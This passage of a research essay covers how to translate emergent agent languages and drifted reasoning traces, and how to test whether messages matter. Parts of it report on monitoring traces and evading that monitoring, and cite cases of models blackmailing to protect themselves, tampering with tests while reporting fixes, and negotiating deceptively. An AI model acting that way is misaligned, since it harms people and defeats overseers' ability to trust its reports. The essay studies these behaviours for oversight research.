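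In back-translation, the model translates a real message into English as best it can, then trains to recover the message from that draft. It also drafts a message for a real English caption and trains to recover the caption. The drafts may be nonsense at first, but the text the model has to recover is always real. As the model gets better at translating in one direction, its drafts become better training data for the other.

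Back-translation doesn't force the model to find the right meanings. A system that turned every giraffe message into a caption about trains, and every such caption back into a giraffe message, would recover everything perfectly. The model needs other clues to rule out this kind of mismatch, such as how often each subject comes up. If tennis players are common in the photographs, they will be common in both the messages and the captions.

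### Scores from four games

Levy and colleagues tried this on languages from four versions of the game, which differ in how the wrong pictures are chosen. If the right picture shows a giraffe, the wrong ones can show anything (the random version), other animals (supercategory) or other giraffes (category). In the fourth version, inter-category, each wrong picture comes from a different category, but the scenes may overlap. For example, pictures of a bicycle and a tennis match may both include a person.

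BLEU, the main score, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a caption, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each photograph had five captions, and the researchers used whichever gave the highest score. The image match comes from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits a picture.

| Source of the messages | Variety of messages, in bits | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Image match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
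| Category game | 6.8 | 7.4 | 0.36 | 0.180 |
| Supercategory game | 9.3 | 6.1 | 0.34 | 0.176 |
| Random game | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.35 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category game | 7.7 | 9.2 | 0.37 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 14.3 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | | 5.65 | 0.36 | |

A BLEU score of 9 is poor by the standards of ordinary translation, though it is more than a hundred times the score for untrained agents. That comparison overstates the method's success. None of the phrases the translator produced from the untrained agents' messages appeared in its English training text, so it evidently never learned to write captions from them. A translator that ignored the messages and wrote typical captions would also have beaten the untrained agents' score, because captions resemble one another. A fairer test would score each translation against the captions of a different photograph and measure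 how far the score drops.

It is harder to score well on the image match with a typical caption. Real captions score 0.29, so the translations covered between 18 and 29 percent of the gap between the untrained agents' score and that of human-written captions. The differences between the four games on this measure are well within the margin of error.

A side experiment by Levy and colleagues provides separate evidence that the messages carry information about a picture's subject. They took photographs that each showed only one kind of object and sorted them by the message they received. For 67 percent of the messages, more than half of the pictures belonged to one broad category, such as animals. For 23 percent, more than nine tenths did. The remaining 33 percent of the messages had no dominant subject among the listed categories.

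The Chinese captions were a check on the method in a language people can read. They scored lower than most of the agent languages, but this doesn't mean that the agent languages are closer to English than Chinese is. The system had only about 30,000 Chinese captions to learn from, and those captions contain more information than the agents' messages.

We know what the Chinese means, so we can also see how the method fails. One caption says two zebras are strolling across grassland, and the system translated it as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." Another says a tennis player is bending down to return a ball, but the translation describes a man standing on a court and holding a racquet. Both translations are good English, and someone who couldn't read Chinese would have no reason to doubt them.

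### Blue shirts and computer mice

The agents' messages carry much less information than a caption does. In the category game they had an entropy of 6.8 bits, equivalent to a code with about 110 equally common messages. Even in the supercategory game, the equivalent number was only about 620. Between 93 and 99 percent of the messages sent for test pictures had also already occurred in training. The result is more like a phrasebook than a language, and its few hundred entries are too few to specify details such as what everyone in a picture is wearing.

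The translations do, though:

| A person's caption | Translation of the message |
|---|---|
| A woman on a court with a tennis racket. | A man on a court with a tennis racket. |
| A man in a black shirt is holding a cell phone. | A person in a blue shirt is holding a cell phone. |
| Two people standing in front of a truck. | Two people are standing in front of a bus. |
| A white table with a laptop and another monitor. | A table with a laptop and a mouse. |

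Levy and colleagues chose these examples from the thousand translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical ones are presumably worse. In each case, the main subject is right. (One translation matches its caption word for word: symbol 44 followed by five 53s came out as "Two men are playing a video game together." The message about the bus also begins with 44, which may mean two people, although two examples don't prove much.)

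The translator produced "A table with a laptop and a mouse", but there is no mouse in the picture. Levy and colleagues think that the translator had learned how long captions usually are and filled the remaining space with something that often appears with a laptop. The blue shirt may have a similar origin. A person who reads the caption can't tell that the laptop came from the message and the mouse from the translator.

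### Which languages translated best

Levy and colleagues expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate, but the most varied code, from the supercategory game, had the lowest BLEU score. The category game was the hardest for the agents but produced the simplest code, perhaps because the senders relied on things like camera angle and background. The category code's lead over the supercategory code was larger when translating from English into messages, where it scored 39 and the supercategory code scored 15. Most category messages end in a string of 53s, which makes them easy to predict.

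The scores for a code's structure were not consistently related to translation quality. Translation was better when adjusted mutual information was higher and, by one measure, when topographic similarity was higher. But it was worse for codes in which single symbols or positions stood for single features, which are the codes that a dictionary suits best. Levy and colleagues suggest that such codes carry more detail, which is hard to translate. Translation that matched whole messages, as a phrasebook does, would produce the same pattern, because adjusted mutual information is the only score that treats each message as a whole. Levy and colleagues translated only three languages from each game, so both explanations are guesses.

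They also checked whether the pictures that translated well from one language translated well from another. They found no correlation, even between runs of the same game that differed only in their seed. They conclude that each run develops its own language, which fits everything else we know about these games. But some pictures should be easier to describe in any language, as a man with a tennis racket should be easier than a cluttered street. Since the scores show no correlation at all, much of any one picture's score may be luck.

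In practice, each new run needs a new translator. These took about 48 hours to train, twice as long as the agents themselves.

### When unpaired translation should be possible

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) had already set out conditions under which a translator could succeed without paired text. The work was motivated by sperm whale communication. Two of the researchers, Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, later worked with Levy on the agent languages.

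One example uses three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and four English sentences, "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea". We don't know which Welsh sentence matches which English one. "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it is probably "eat". Only one English sentence repeats a noun, so "siarc" is "shark". "Eog" shares a sentence with "siarc", so it should be "salmon", and that leaves "herring" for "bennog". This translation is roughly correct. The method works because the two sets of sentences describe the same food chain and each word keeps its meaning from one sentence to the next.

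In the general theory, the translator has no English sentences known to correspond to the source. It has a prior, ρ, which gives the plausibility of any English text as a translation. A language model could supply this if we told it what kind of speaker to expect. Out of a fixed family of translators, we choose the translator *f* whose output is the most plausible overall, which means the one with the lowest value of

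sum over source texts *x* of log [1 ÷ ρ(*f*(*x*))]

The theory mainly covers translators that never give two source texts the same translation. Without a rule like this, the top-scoring translator would translate every text as the most plausible sentence in English.

Plausibility can pick out the right translator because wrong ones sooner or later produce nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow." Suppose that a translator gets a share ε of texts wrong, and that each wrong translation has a probability α of being recognisable nonsense. Its chance of getting through *m* different texts without being caught is about e^(−αε*m*). If there are *N* translators to choose from, we can expect to eliminate all those with an error rate of ε once *N* × e^(−αε*m*) is well below 1. The error rate of the survivor is therefore at most about

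ln *N* ÷ (α × *m*)

This bound leaves out a constant factor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form for a simple model of language, and a related one for languages built like the food chain. They tested both on small artificial languages, not on whale communication.

By this formula, translation without paired text requires many different texts, a translator with few adjustable parameters, and enough common ground between the speakers that a wrong translation often sounds absurd. A more complex source language helps because there are more ways to catch a mistake.

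A phrasebook with a separate entry for every message fails the first condition. *N* grows so fast with the number of messages that the bound never falls below 1, however much text there is. The plausibility of one entry doesn't limit what the others can mean.

Levy and colleagues made progress because they had a clue that the theory deliberately leaves out. The formal models treat all source texts as equally common, but in the giraffe game some subjects come up far more often than others, in both the messages and the captions. Their English text also described the same collection of photographs the agents had played with, which narrowed the possible topics to things like tennis, giraffes or buses before the translator processed any messages. As they note, this kind of translation can get much worse when the two sets of text come from different domains. If the English text had been court judgments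 instead of captions, the translator would presumably have learned to produce fluent legal prose instead of descriptions of the photographs.

### Translating a few dozen odd words

In theory, a drifted trace is much easier to translate than whale communication. Most of the words still have their English meanings, so the translator has to work out only the ones that don't. Suppose there are 50 of these, each with 1,000 candidate meanings. The number of possible dictionaries is 1,000 to the power of 50, but its natural logarithm is only 345. If a wrong meaning produces nonsense one time in ten, then about 35,000 different passages, which an AI company could collect in an afternoon, should bring the error rate down to 10 percent.

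The calculation assumes that each word has one meaning, but Apollo's attempt at a dictionary for o3 failed because the meanings depend so heavily on context. It also assumes that wrong readings are easy to notice. "Disclaim illusions" already sounds so absurd that hardly any reading of "illusions" would make it sound worse. If only one wrong reading in a thousand stood out, we would need 3.5 million passages. The translator's builder also needs to know what plausible reasoning looks like. There is plenty of readable text on grade-school mathematics, but there may be nothing like the captions for a proof that no human has found.

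Developers could instead make rough pairs, for example by using an earlier version of the same model, saved before its language drifted. Both versions can attempt the same problem, and the early trace can serve as a translation of the late one. This might work when a problem has only one sensible route to the answer. On a harder problem, the early version may take another route or fail. If Sullivan and Koller are right that new abilities bring new language, the drift will be worst on the problems that the early version can't solve.

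Like the captions, readable solutions by people or other models are about the same thing as the trace but don't have the same meaning. A translator trained on them would tend to turn every trace into a textbook solution, even when the model had guessed.

The model's own summary is more promising, because the model can read the trace when it writes the summary. But the summary is also the model's report to the user, and it may leave things out. Suppose a coding agent decides in its trace to make the tests exit early, then reports that it has fixed the bug. A translator trained on such pairs will learn to translate talk of exiting early as fixing bugs. It would be worse than no translator, because a monitor could have understood the original trace.

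The theory suggests that keeping the translator simple would limit this damage. It could copy ordinary English unchanged and replace only words on a list of odd ones, showing the original beside each replacement. It then couldn't rewrite a plain statement about the tests. The output would be ugly, and some words would have to stay untranslated.

### Fluent readings of empty text

A large language model is the obvious translator for a drifted trace, but it is very complex. It can give each passage whatever reading sounds most natural, without having to keep a word's meaning consistent across passages.

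A language model can also estimate how likely people are to write a given sentence. Goldwasser and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". These estimates help a translator rule out mistakes, but a translator that relied on them too heavily would change "father" to "mother" even if a whale had reported that a calf nursed from its father. Monitors of reasoning traces are looking for similarly unlikely statements. Because an agent disabling tests is more surprising than an agent running them, the translator will tend to choose the innocent reading where the wording is unclear.

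When Levy and colleagues' translator learned from untrained agents, whose messages meant nothing, it produced obvious rubbish. A modern language model will write a neat paragraph about almost anything, so its failures are harder to notice. We could test for this by replacing the odd words in a drifted passage with other odd words picked at random, then asking the model to translate both versions. If both translations are equally smooth and confident, the smoothness is no evidence that the translation of the original passage is right.

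The tools people use translate a milder dialect. *Compile by Training* (2026) describes a translator that works in both directions between Claudish and English. Deng, Nie and Shieber wrote a description of what each direction should do, and larger language models turned it into example pairs. They then trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on those pairs. The web version handled 100,747 requests in about its first 11 days.

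Its paired text is therefore synthetic on both sides. The instructions require the translator to preserve meaning, but Deng and colleagues report no test of whether it does. The general method scored 83.6 percent on a benchmark of other text tasks, and they warn that a small model may inherit its teachers' errors. Not knowing whether the translator preserves meaning hardly matters for prose that a programmer could have deciphered anyway, but it would matter a great deal for "Ear illusions."

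Some users avoid the problem by telling the model to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English. This may help with text written for users, but a monitor is meant to read what the model writes when it has no such instructions.

Translation can also seem to improve a text just by making it more ordinary. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 language models, then machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English. For most of the leading models, this removed many of the oddities, including rare word pairs and nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it". Clark and colleagues treat the result as a paraphrase with the same meaning, which is reasonable for counting habits of style. But the system would favour common words whether or not it translated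 the sentence correctly. If it replaced "watchers" with "viewers" in a reasoning trace, the trace would read better, but we would know no more about who was watching.

To measure how often a translator invents things, we need odd text whose meaning we already know. Sullivan and Koller mention that Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted models to compress text into a form that other models can read but people can't. The original text is then a correct translation. An experimenter could have a second model expand the compressed version, then count the claims in the expansion that aren't in the original. A high count would be a good reason not to trust the translator, but a low count wouldn't prove that it could read o3's reasoning, since shorthand made on request is probably more regular than language that drifted during training.

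### Translating back again

For future work, Levy and colleagues propose a check that needs no captions. The system translates a message into English and back into symbols, and the receiver has to find the picture using the new message. If the receiver can still find the right picture after the message has been translated into "A table with a laptop" and back, the English has probably kept what the receiver needed. Testing the receiver is better than comparing the two messages, because different strings of symbols may mean the same thing to it.

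The round-trip check would catch a translation that had lost something important. It would miss an added detail like "and a mouse", because the system could ignore those words when translating back and still produce a good message about a laptop. It would also miss the system that calls giraffes trains, since translating back undoes the mistake. And both directions were trained together on almost exactly this task, so a good score partly measures how well they work together.

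Using a separate system to translate the English back into the agents' language would help. It wouldn't share the first system's private conventions, so it would translate "train" as a message about a train. But it would also have to learn the agents' language, and if it learned from the same two sets of text, it could make the same mistakes. In the giraffe game, we can avoid translating back by giving the English to a person and asking them to choose the picture.

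A round-trip test of a reasoning trace would translate the drifted text into plain English and back. Suppose the translator always renders "watchers" as "users", when the word refers to the graders who score the model's work. If it also turns "users" back into "watchers" every time, the restored trace will be identical to the original. But anyone relying on the English would think the model was reasoning about its users rather than its graders. To find the mistake, we would have to compare the English with something other than the original trace, such as how the model behaves when it has users but no grader.

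## Testing whether the message does any work

Even a perfect translation can mislead us, because the receiver may have ignored the message. Neither a dictionary of symbols nor belief matching can reveal this, since the first records only what the sender does and the second calculates what an ideal listener would conclude. To find out whether a message matters, we have to change it and see whether the receiver acts differently.

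*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it sees or does, from positive listening, where the messages change what the receiver does. Most measures in use at the time detected only positive signalling.

### Two agents at a window

Suppose two agents look out of the same window every morning, and it rains on half the days. Each takes an umbrella exactly when it rains. Before leaving, the sender sends message 1 if it is taking an umbrella and message 2 if it isn't.

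Both agents choose their actions by looking at the rain. The message still predicts the sender's action perfectly, so it carries 1 bit of information about that action. It also predicts the receiver's action perfectly, and anyone who tabulated messages and umbrellas would probably conclude, wrongly, that the receiver was following the sender's advice.

The causal influence of communication, the measure that Lowe and colleagues propose, avoids this mistake by holding the situation fixed. We take one rainy day, deliver message 1, and note how likely the receiver is to choose each action. Then we replay the same day with message 2. The influence on that day is the mutual information between message and action:

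influence = sum over messages *m* and actions *a* of P(*a*, *m*) × log₂ [P(*a*, *m*) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*m*))]

Here P(*a*, *m*) is the weight we give the message times the chance of the action after it. If both messages have a weight of ½, the receiver takes an umbrella either way, so P(umbrella) is 1 and

influence = ½ × log₂ [½ ÷ (1 × ½)] + ½ × log₂ [½ ÷ (1 × ½)] = 0

The same happens on a dry day, so the average influence over days is also 0, even though signalling is perfect. If the receiver had no window and relied on the message, P(umbrella) would be ½, both logarithms would be 1, and the influence would be 1 bit.

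The published algorithm weights each message by how likely the sender is to send it in that situation. Our sender never sends message 2 on a rainy day, so message 2 would get no weight, and the measured influence would be zero even for the receiver without a window. Weighting the messages equally fixes this, but it requires delivering messages that the sender would never have sent, which may confuse the receiver. Tests on reasoning traces have the same problem.

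### Signals that survived scrambling

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on games whose payoffs depended on both players' actions. Both players saw both sets of payoffs, each sent one symbol, and then they acted simultaneously. When the payoffs stayed the same every round, the players didn't learn to communicate. When the payoffs changed every round, the messages began to predict what their sender would do next.

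The researchers then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so nothing a player sent could affect anyone. The table gives the mutual information between a player's message and its own next action, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
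| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The signals were just as informative when scrambling kept anyone from receiving them. The players' rewards were also nearly the same, averaging 1.43 with ordinary training and 1.42 with scrambling in the smallest game. In the ordinary runs, changing the message had almost no influence in 89 percent of the two-action games and 99.9 percent of the eight-action games.

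The last two rows of the table explain where the signals came from. To choose an action, the network has to sort situations internally by what it is going to do. If the same layers also feed the message output, the messages will partly reflect that sorting, even if nobody ever trains the message output. The receiver had little reason to listen, because it could predict the sender's action about as well from the payoffs alone. (Listening can be trained directly. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) built in a bias toward both signalling and listening, which made communication easier to learn.)

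A reasoning model also writes its trace and its answer with the same network, so parts of the trace may predict the answer only because both reflect the same internal calculation.

### Editing a trace

The receiver of a reasoning trace is the model that wrote it, so an experimenter can edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting traces short, paraphrasing them, replacing them with filler and inserting mistakes.

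*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) applies the cutting test to individual questions. If a ten-step trace is cut after step three and the model already gives its final answer, the other seven steps count as unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. That seems too strict if the model used those steps to check its work and found no mistake.

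Paraphrasing tests whether a trace's exact wording matters. If a model hid information in its choice of words, rewording the early part of the trace would destroy that information, and the model would have to start again. Lanham and colleagues found no sign that information hidden this way was an important source of accuracy in the traces they tested.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn three of these edits into scores. They record the probability *p* of the model's answer after its own trace, and the probability *p′* of the same answer after an edit:

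score = (ln *p* − ln *p′*) ÷ −(ln *p* + ln *p′*)

One edit removes the trace. Another replaces it with an equally long trace about a different kind of problem, which tests whether the content matters or only the presence of some text. For both edits, a score near 0 means the edit made no difference, and a score near 1 means the model relied on what the edit removed. The third edit is a paraphrase, for which the sign of the score is reversed.

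The scores are hard to compare across questions. If removing the trace lowers the probability of the answer from 90 to 10 percent, the score is 0.91. If it lowers the probability from 99 to 90 percent, the score is still 0.83, although the trace hardly mattered.

To validate the scores, Liu and colleagues trained copies of a small open model to have known faults. One wrote its reasoning in a fixed code, another wrote about an irrelevant task, and a third received the answer along with the question. They report that the scores distinguished these faults. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases of ordinary reasoning, which it could do because it understood the English. Nobody can reliably paraphrase "disclaim illusions" without knowing what it means, so the paraphrase test is the least useful one for text like this, which most needs testing.

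### Jose's survey

The best-known removal test on strange text is in Jose (2025), *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which examined 14 models. GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility. R1 attempted 100 questions from a graduate-level science test three times each, with the multiple-choice options removed to make the questions harder.

R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters in their reasoning, then gave a coherent final answer. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and legibility fell as questions got harder.

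Jose then cut traces off at a threshold of legibility and made the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53 percent. Sullivan and Koller take this to show that the strange text is useful to the model and "therefore legible to" it. Jose was less certain and listed hidden messages, leftover habits and side effects of training as possible explanations.

The survey has serious problems. After *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* showed that most of R1's gibberish disappeared with a different host, Jose agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that some of the survey's claims were unsupported. Jose also acknowledged that GPT-4o had given bad scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar problems with AI judges and with reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought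 Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) also used an AI judge, but found that several frontier models wrote legible traces containing most of the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer.

On the questions where R1's original traces were worst, it was wrong 78 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent on the same questions with the other host. So the gibberish was no better than readable reasoning. It might still have been better than stopping, which is the comparison the removal test makes. Jose still thinks the models got some use out of their illegible text, and suspects that the Qwen family's results depend less on the host.

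In another experiment, which involved no editing, Jose had the model answer each of 100 questions 100 times and checked whether the more legible attempts were more often right. Overall, legibility and accuracy had very little relationship. Accuracy rose with legibility on many individual questions and fell on many others, though with so many questions we would expect some of these trends by chance.

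### What a fall in accuracy can mean

Cutting off a trace removes everything after the cut, including any readable reasoning. So even if R1 had been running properly, we couldn't work out from the 53 percent fall how much the strange words contributed.

An unfinished trace can also be worse than none. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53 percent of mathematics problems right with no reasoning, but only 17 percent when its reasoning stopped at half the usual length. xAI's Grok still got 80 to 90 percent right with less than a third of its usual reasoning. A large fall in accuracy may therefore depend more on how a particular model handles interruption than on the missing text.

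These tests can also err in the other direction. Experimenters usually stop a model's reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, but Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn’t Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes carry on reasoning in the answer. A model that does this can replace the reasoning the experimenter removed, which makes the removed reasoning look unimportant.

It would be better to remove only the strange passages. Models can tolerate a lot of removal. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) removed steps that its method classed as noise from a small Qwen model's traces, shortening them by about 70 percent. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 81.43 to 80.00 percent. *PEAR* (2025) deleted individual tokens, starting with those the model had generated with the least confidence. Accuracy held steady or improved when 60 to 80 percent of the tokens remained, but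 fell sharply at 40 percent or below.

These results suggest that a trace can be edited without wrecking the model's performance. But a shortened trace may still contain the answer, which the model can simply copy. A fair comparison would delete the same number of ordinary words and exclude any trace that still contains the answer.

Even when a targeted deletion lowers accuracy, the deleted text may have had no content. Lowe and colleagues gave this warning about their own agents, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages were empty. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports a small example in a reasoning model.

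In one experiment, Qwen3-235B received two school maths problems at once and was rewarded for getting the second one right. A monitor lowered the reward if the reasoning about the first problem contained anything relevant to the second. The model learned to write an empty first trace and got 96.5 percent of the second problems right. Removing the empty trace lowered this to 94.4 percent, and putting a single random token in its place restored the original score. The score evidently depended on something being there, regardless of its content.

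That effect was only two points, so it can't explain a fall of 53 percent by itself. It does show that Sullivan and Koller's "therefore" is too quick. Several replacements would be more informative than one deletion. Here is what we should expect to happen to accuracy if we edited only the odd passages in a trace:

| Edit | The words carry content about this problem | They only take up space | The model is just used to seeing them |
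|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the passage | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Replace it with counting of the same length | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Replace it with an odd passage from another problem | Falls | No change | No change |

Deletion is the most common of the three tests and the only one that can't distinguish between the explanations. The table oversimplifies the case of a word like o3's "craft", which seems to mark the point where the model starts its answer. Replacing it with "marinade" might change what the model does next, even though neither word contains anything about the problem. No one seems to have published these comparisons for o3.

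### Counting to a hundred

Text without content helps some models, as in the middle column of the table. Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models problems in arithmetic and four-digit multiplication and had them answer immediately. In one condition, they placed the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. This sequence was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them. Each prompt also included ten solved examples in the same format.

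| Model | Arithmetic, without and with counting | Multiplication, without and with counting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

More room to calculate can't fully explain why filler tokens help a model. In one multiplication test, filler still helped Qwen when the experimenters prevented the filler tokens from drawing on the question. The kind of filler also mattered, and the best kind differed between models. Some sequences improved Qwen's multiplication, but counting didn't.

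The extra text could also support a second, hidden task. The experimenters told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so in 33.5 percent of those cases when it didn't count and 44.5 percent when it did. A translator could translate every token of the count correctly and learn nothing about what the model was calculating.

Baherwani and colleagues point out that these gains are small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning. But if a model does worse without its odd words, researchers should still check whether it would do just as well with counting in their place.

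### Readable reasoning after the decision

The opposite case is a trace full of sensible reasoning that has no effect on the answer. Boppana and colleagues looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by interrupting the models and forcing them to answer early. They also asked a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the model's answer from the trace so far.

One easy question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. A decoder reading R1's internal activations assigned more than 90 percent probability to the eventual answer before the trace began, and that probability never dropped.

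To compare whole sets of questions, the researchers measured the difference between how fast the forced answers improved and how fast the monitor did. The difference is zero if both improve at the same rate. For R1, it was 0.505 on the easy questions and 0.010 on graduate-level science. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.334 on the easy questions and 0.185 on the science questions, which is still a considerable gap for hard questions.

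The monitor's instructions let it answer "N/A" whenever the text didn't settle the matter, and this caution may explain some of the gap on easy questions. Stopping R1 early provided more direct evidence. When the researchers stopped it as soon as the decoder was 95 percent confident, R1 kept 97 percent of its accuracy on the easy questions and used 68 percent fewer tokens. With a threshold of 80 percent, it also kept 97 percent of its accuracy on the harder science questions and used half the tokens. Much of R1's reasoning was apparently dispensable even on hard questions.

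Some of the hesitation in R1's traces reflected real uncertainty. Reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared about half as often per step in traces where the decoder was confident throughout. But they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the decoder's prediction, so a monitor can't use a "wait" in the text to pinpoint when the model's internal answer changed.

### Letting the model write the replacement

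Lowe and colleagues suggested that, in larger games, experimenters should sample alternatives from the messages the sender tends to send instead of trying every possible one. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) do something similar with reasoning traces. They delete a sentence, let the model continue from that point many times, and compare the outcomes.

They used a scenario in which AI agents sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. At first, all types of sentence looked about equally important. But the models often wrote the deleted idea again a few lines later, so they kept resampling until it no longer reappeared.

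After that, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as important. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed the outcomes (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). A monitor would flag that sentence, and its literal meaning is clear, but it doesn't seem to be why the models blackmailed anyone.

Resampling also showed that handwritten edits can be misleading. When the experimenters inserted their own sentences of doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail barely changed. When they instead chose sentences with the same meaning from the model's own continuations, some reduced blackmail by up to 100 percent. The model had often continued as if the handwritten sentences weren't there. An artificial edit can therefore make text look less important than it is, and crude truncation can have the opposite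 effect.

Drifted text complicates this test because a model that writes in an odd dialect will probably replace one odd passage with another that means much the same. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) handles this problem in ordinary English by using a sentence-comparison program to count only replacements that differ enough in meaning. That program would be unreliable on drifted phrases such as "parted illusions", for the same reason that a paraphraser would be.

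### Important text with the wrong meaning

Even if a passage passes all these tests and changing it changes the answer, we still don't know what it means. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They picked 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied the opening sentences into a prompt that had no hint. The more they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The sentences influenced the answer, but nobody could have learned about the professor by reading them. Among other effects, the hint made the word "Wait" appear 30 percent less often.

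Text can also help for reasons other than its correctness. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school maths problems with traces that a program could check line by line. On problems like those in training, nearly every right answer came with a valid trace. On unfamiliar problems, writing a trace still improved accuracy substantially, even though right answers no longer reliably came with valid traces.

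The influential token may not be where a reader would look. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) locates tokens after which a model's chance of success drops sharply, and finds that deleting just one of them can make a failing trace succeed. In one competition problem, the model's arithmetic mistake was at neither of the two tokens that had lowered its chance of success.

### Using the test on a translation

Unlike the methods in earlier sections, these tests require no dictionary, captions or list of the states a message could describe. But only someone who can put words into a model's trace can run them, and several companies don't allow outsiders to do that. Macar and colleagues also generated 100 continuations per sentence, which would take a lot of compute for a trace that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

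The tests can't produce a translation, but they can help check one. If someone thinks that "watchers" means the graders who score the model's work, a developer could replace the word with "graders" in some runs and "users" in others, then let the model continue. If the model behaves as it did before with "graders" but differently with "users", the proposed meaning has some support. Translating back has the weakness that two matching mistakes can cancel out, which this test avoids because the model has to act on the English. It would work only for passages that affect what the model does, since the test couldn't show which meaning was right if neither replacement changed anything.

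A passage may be worth reading even if it has no effect. The messages in Lowe and colleagues' games were useless to the other player, but they predicted what the sender would do next, so an eavesdropper could have used them, and a monitor is in the same position. If a coding agent tends to write "illusions" shortly before it tampers with a test, the word is a useful warning whether or not it helps cause the tampering.

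The warning is less secure, however, if the model doesn't need the word to complete its task. A model loses reward for dropping a passage only if it needs that passage, so the next round of training might remove the word while leaving the tampering as it was.

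## Agents that began with human language and drifted

The agents in the guessing games started with meaningless symbols. A few researchers instead taught agents a human language first and then trained them by reward, which is roughly how companies build reasoning models. The language still drifted, but because these researchers usually knew what a message should mean, they could measure the drift and compare ways of stopping it.

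### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks at Facebook to negotiate. Two players see the same five to seven items, such as a book, two hats and three balls. The items are worth a total of 10 points to each player, but their individual values are private and may differ, so a hat may be worth 4 points to one player and nothing to the other. The players exchange messages until one of them declares a deal, then each reports what they agreed to. If the reports conflict, both score zero.

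After learning to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, the networks wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers had one network practise against another and rewarded it with the points it won. When both networks learned from these games, their messages diverged from human language. This isn't surprising, since two partners that learn together can settle on any use of words that wins points. The paper mentions the divergence in one sentence and gives no examples.

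To limit this drift, Lewis and colleagues froze one of the partners, so the learner had to communicate with a network trained only on human language. They also trained the learner to imitate a batch of human dialogues after every four reward-based updates. With both measures, its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and part of that increase may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

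Facebook's researchers wanted agents that could bargain with people, so they changed a training setting that was spoiling the English. The paper already included tests of the resulting agents against human players when news stories that summer wrongly claimed that Facebook had shut its agents down in alarm because they had invented a secret language.

The version of the agent that bargained hardest sometimes opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. Its English was correct, but "I agree" no longer meant that it agreed. In the human dialogues, such words usually come near the end, and the other player rarely bargains any further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to use them to get its own offer accepted.

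The agents also learned to feign interest in worthless items so that they could later concede them. In that case the words kept their ordinary meanings, but the message was misleading.

### French to German by way of English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game that let them check every message against a correct version. Agent A translates French into English, and agent B translates English into German. Each first learns its own job from translated talks. They then practise together on captions of photographs:

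1. Agent A gets a French caption and writes an English message.
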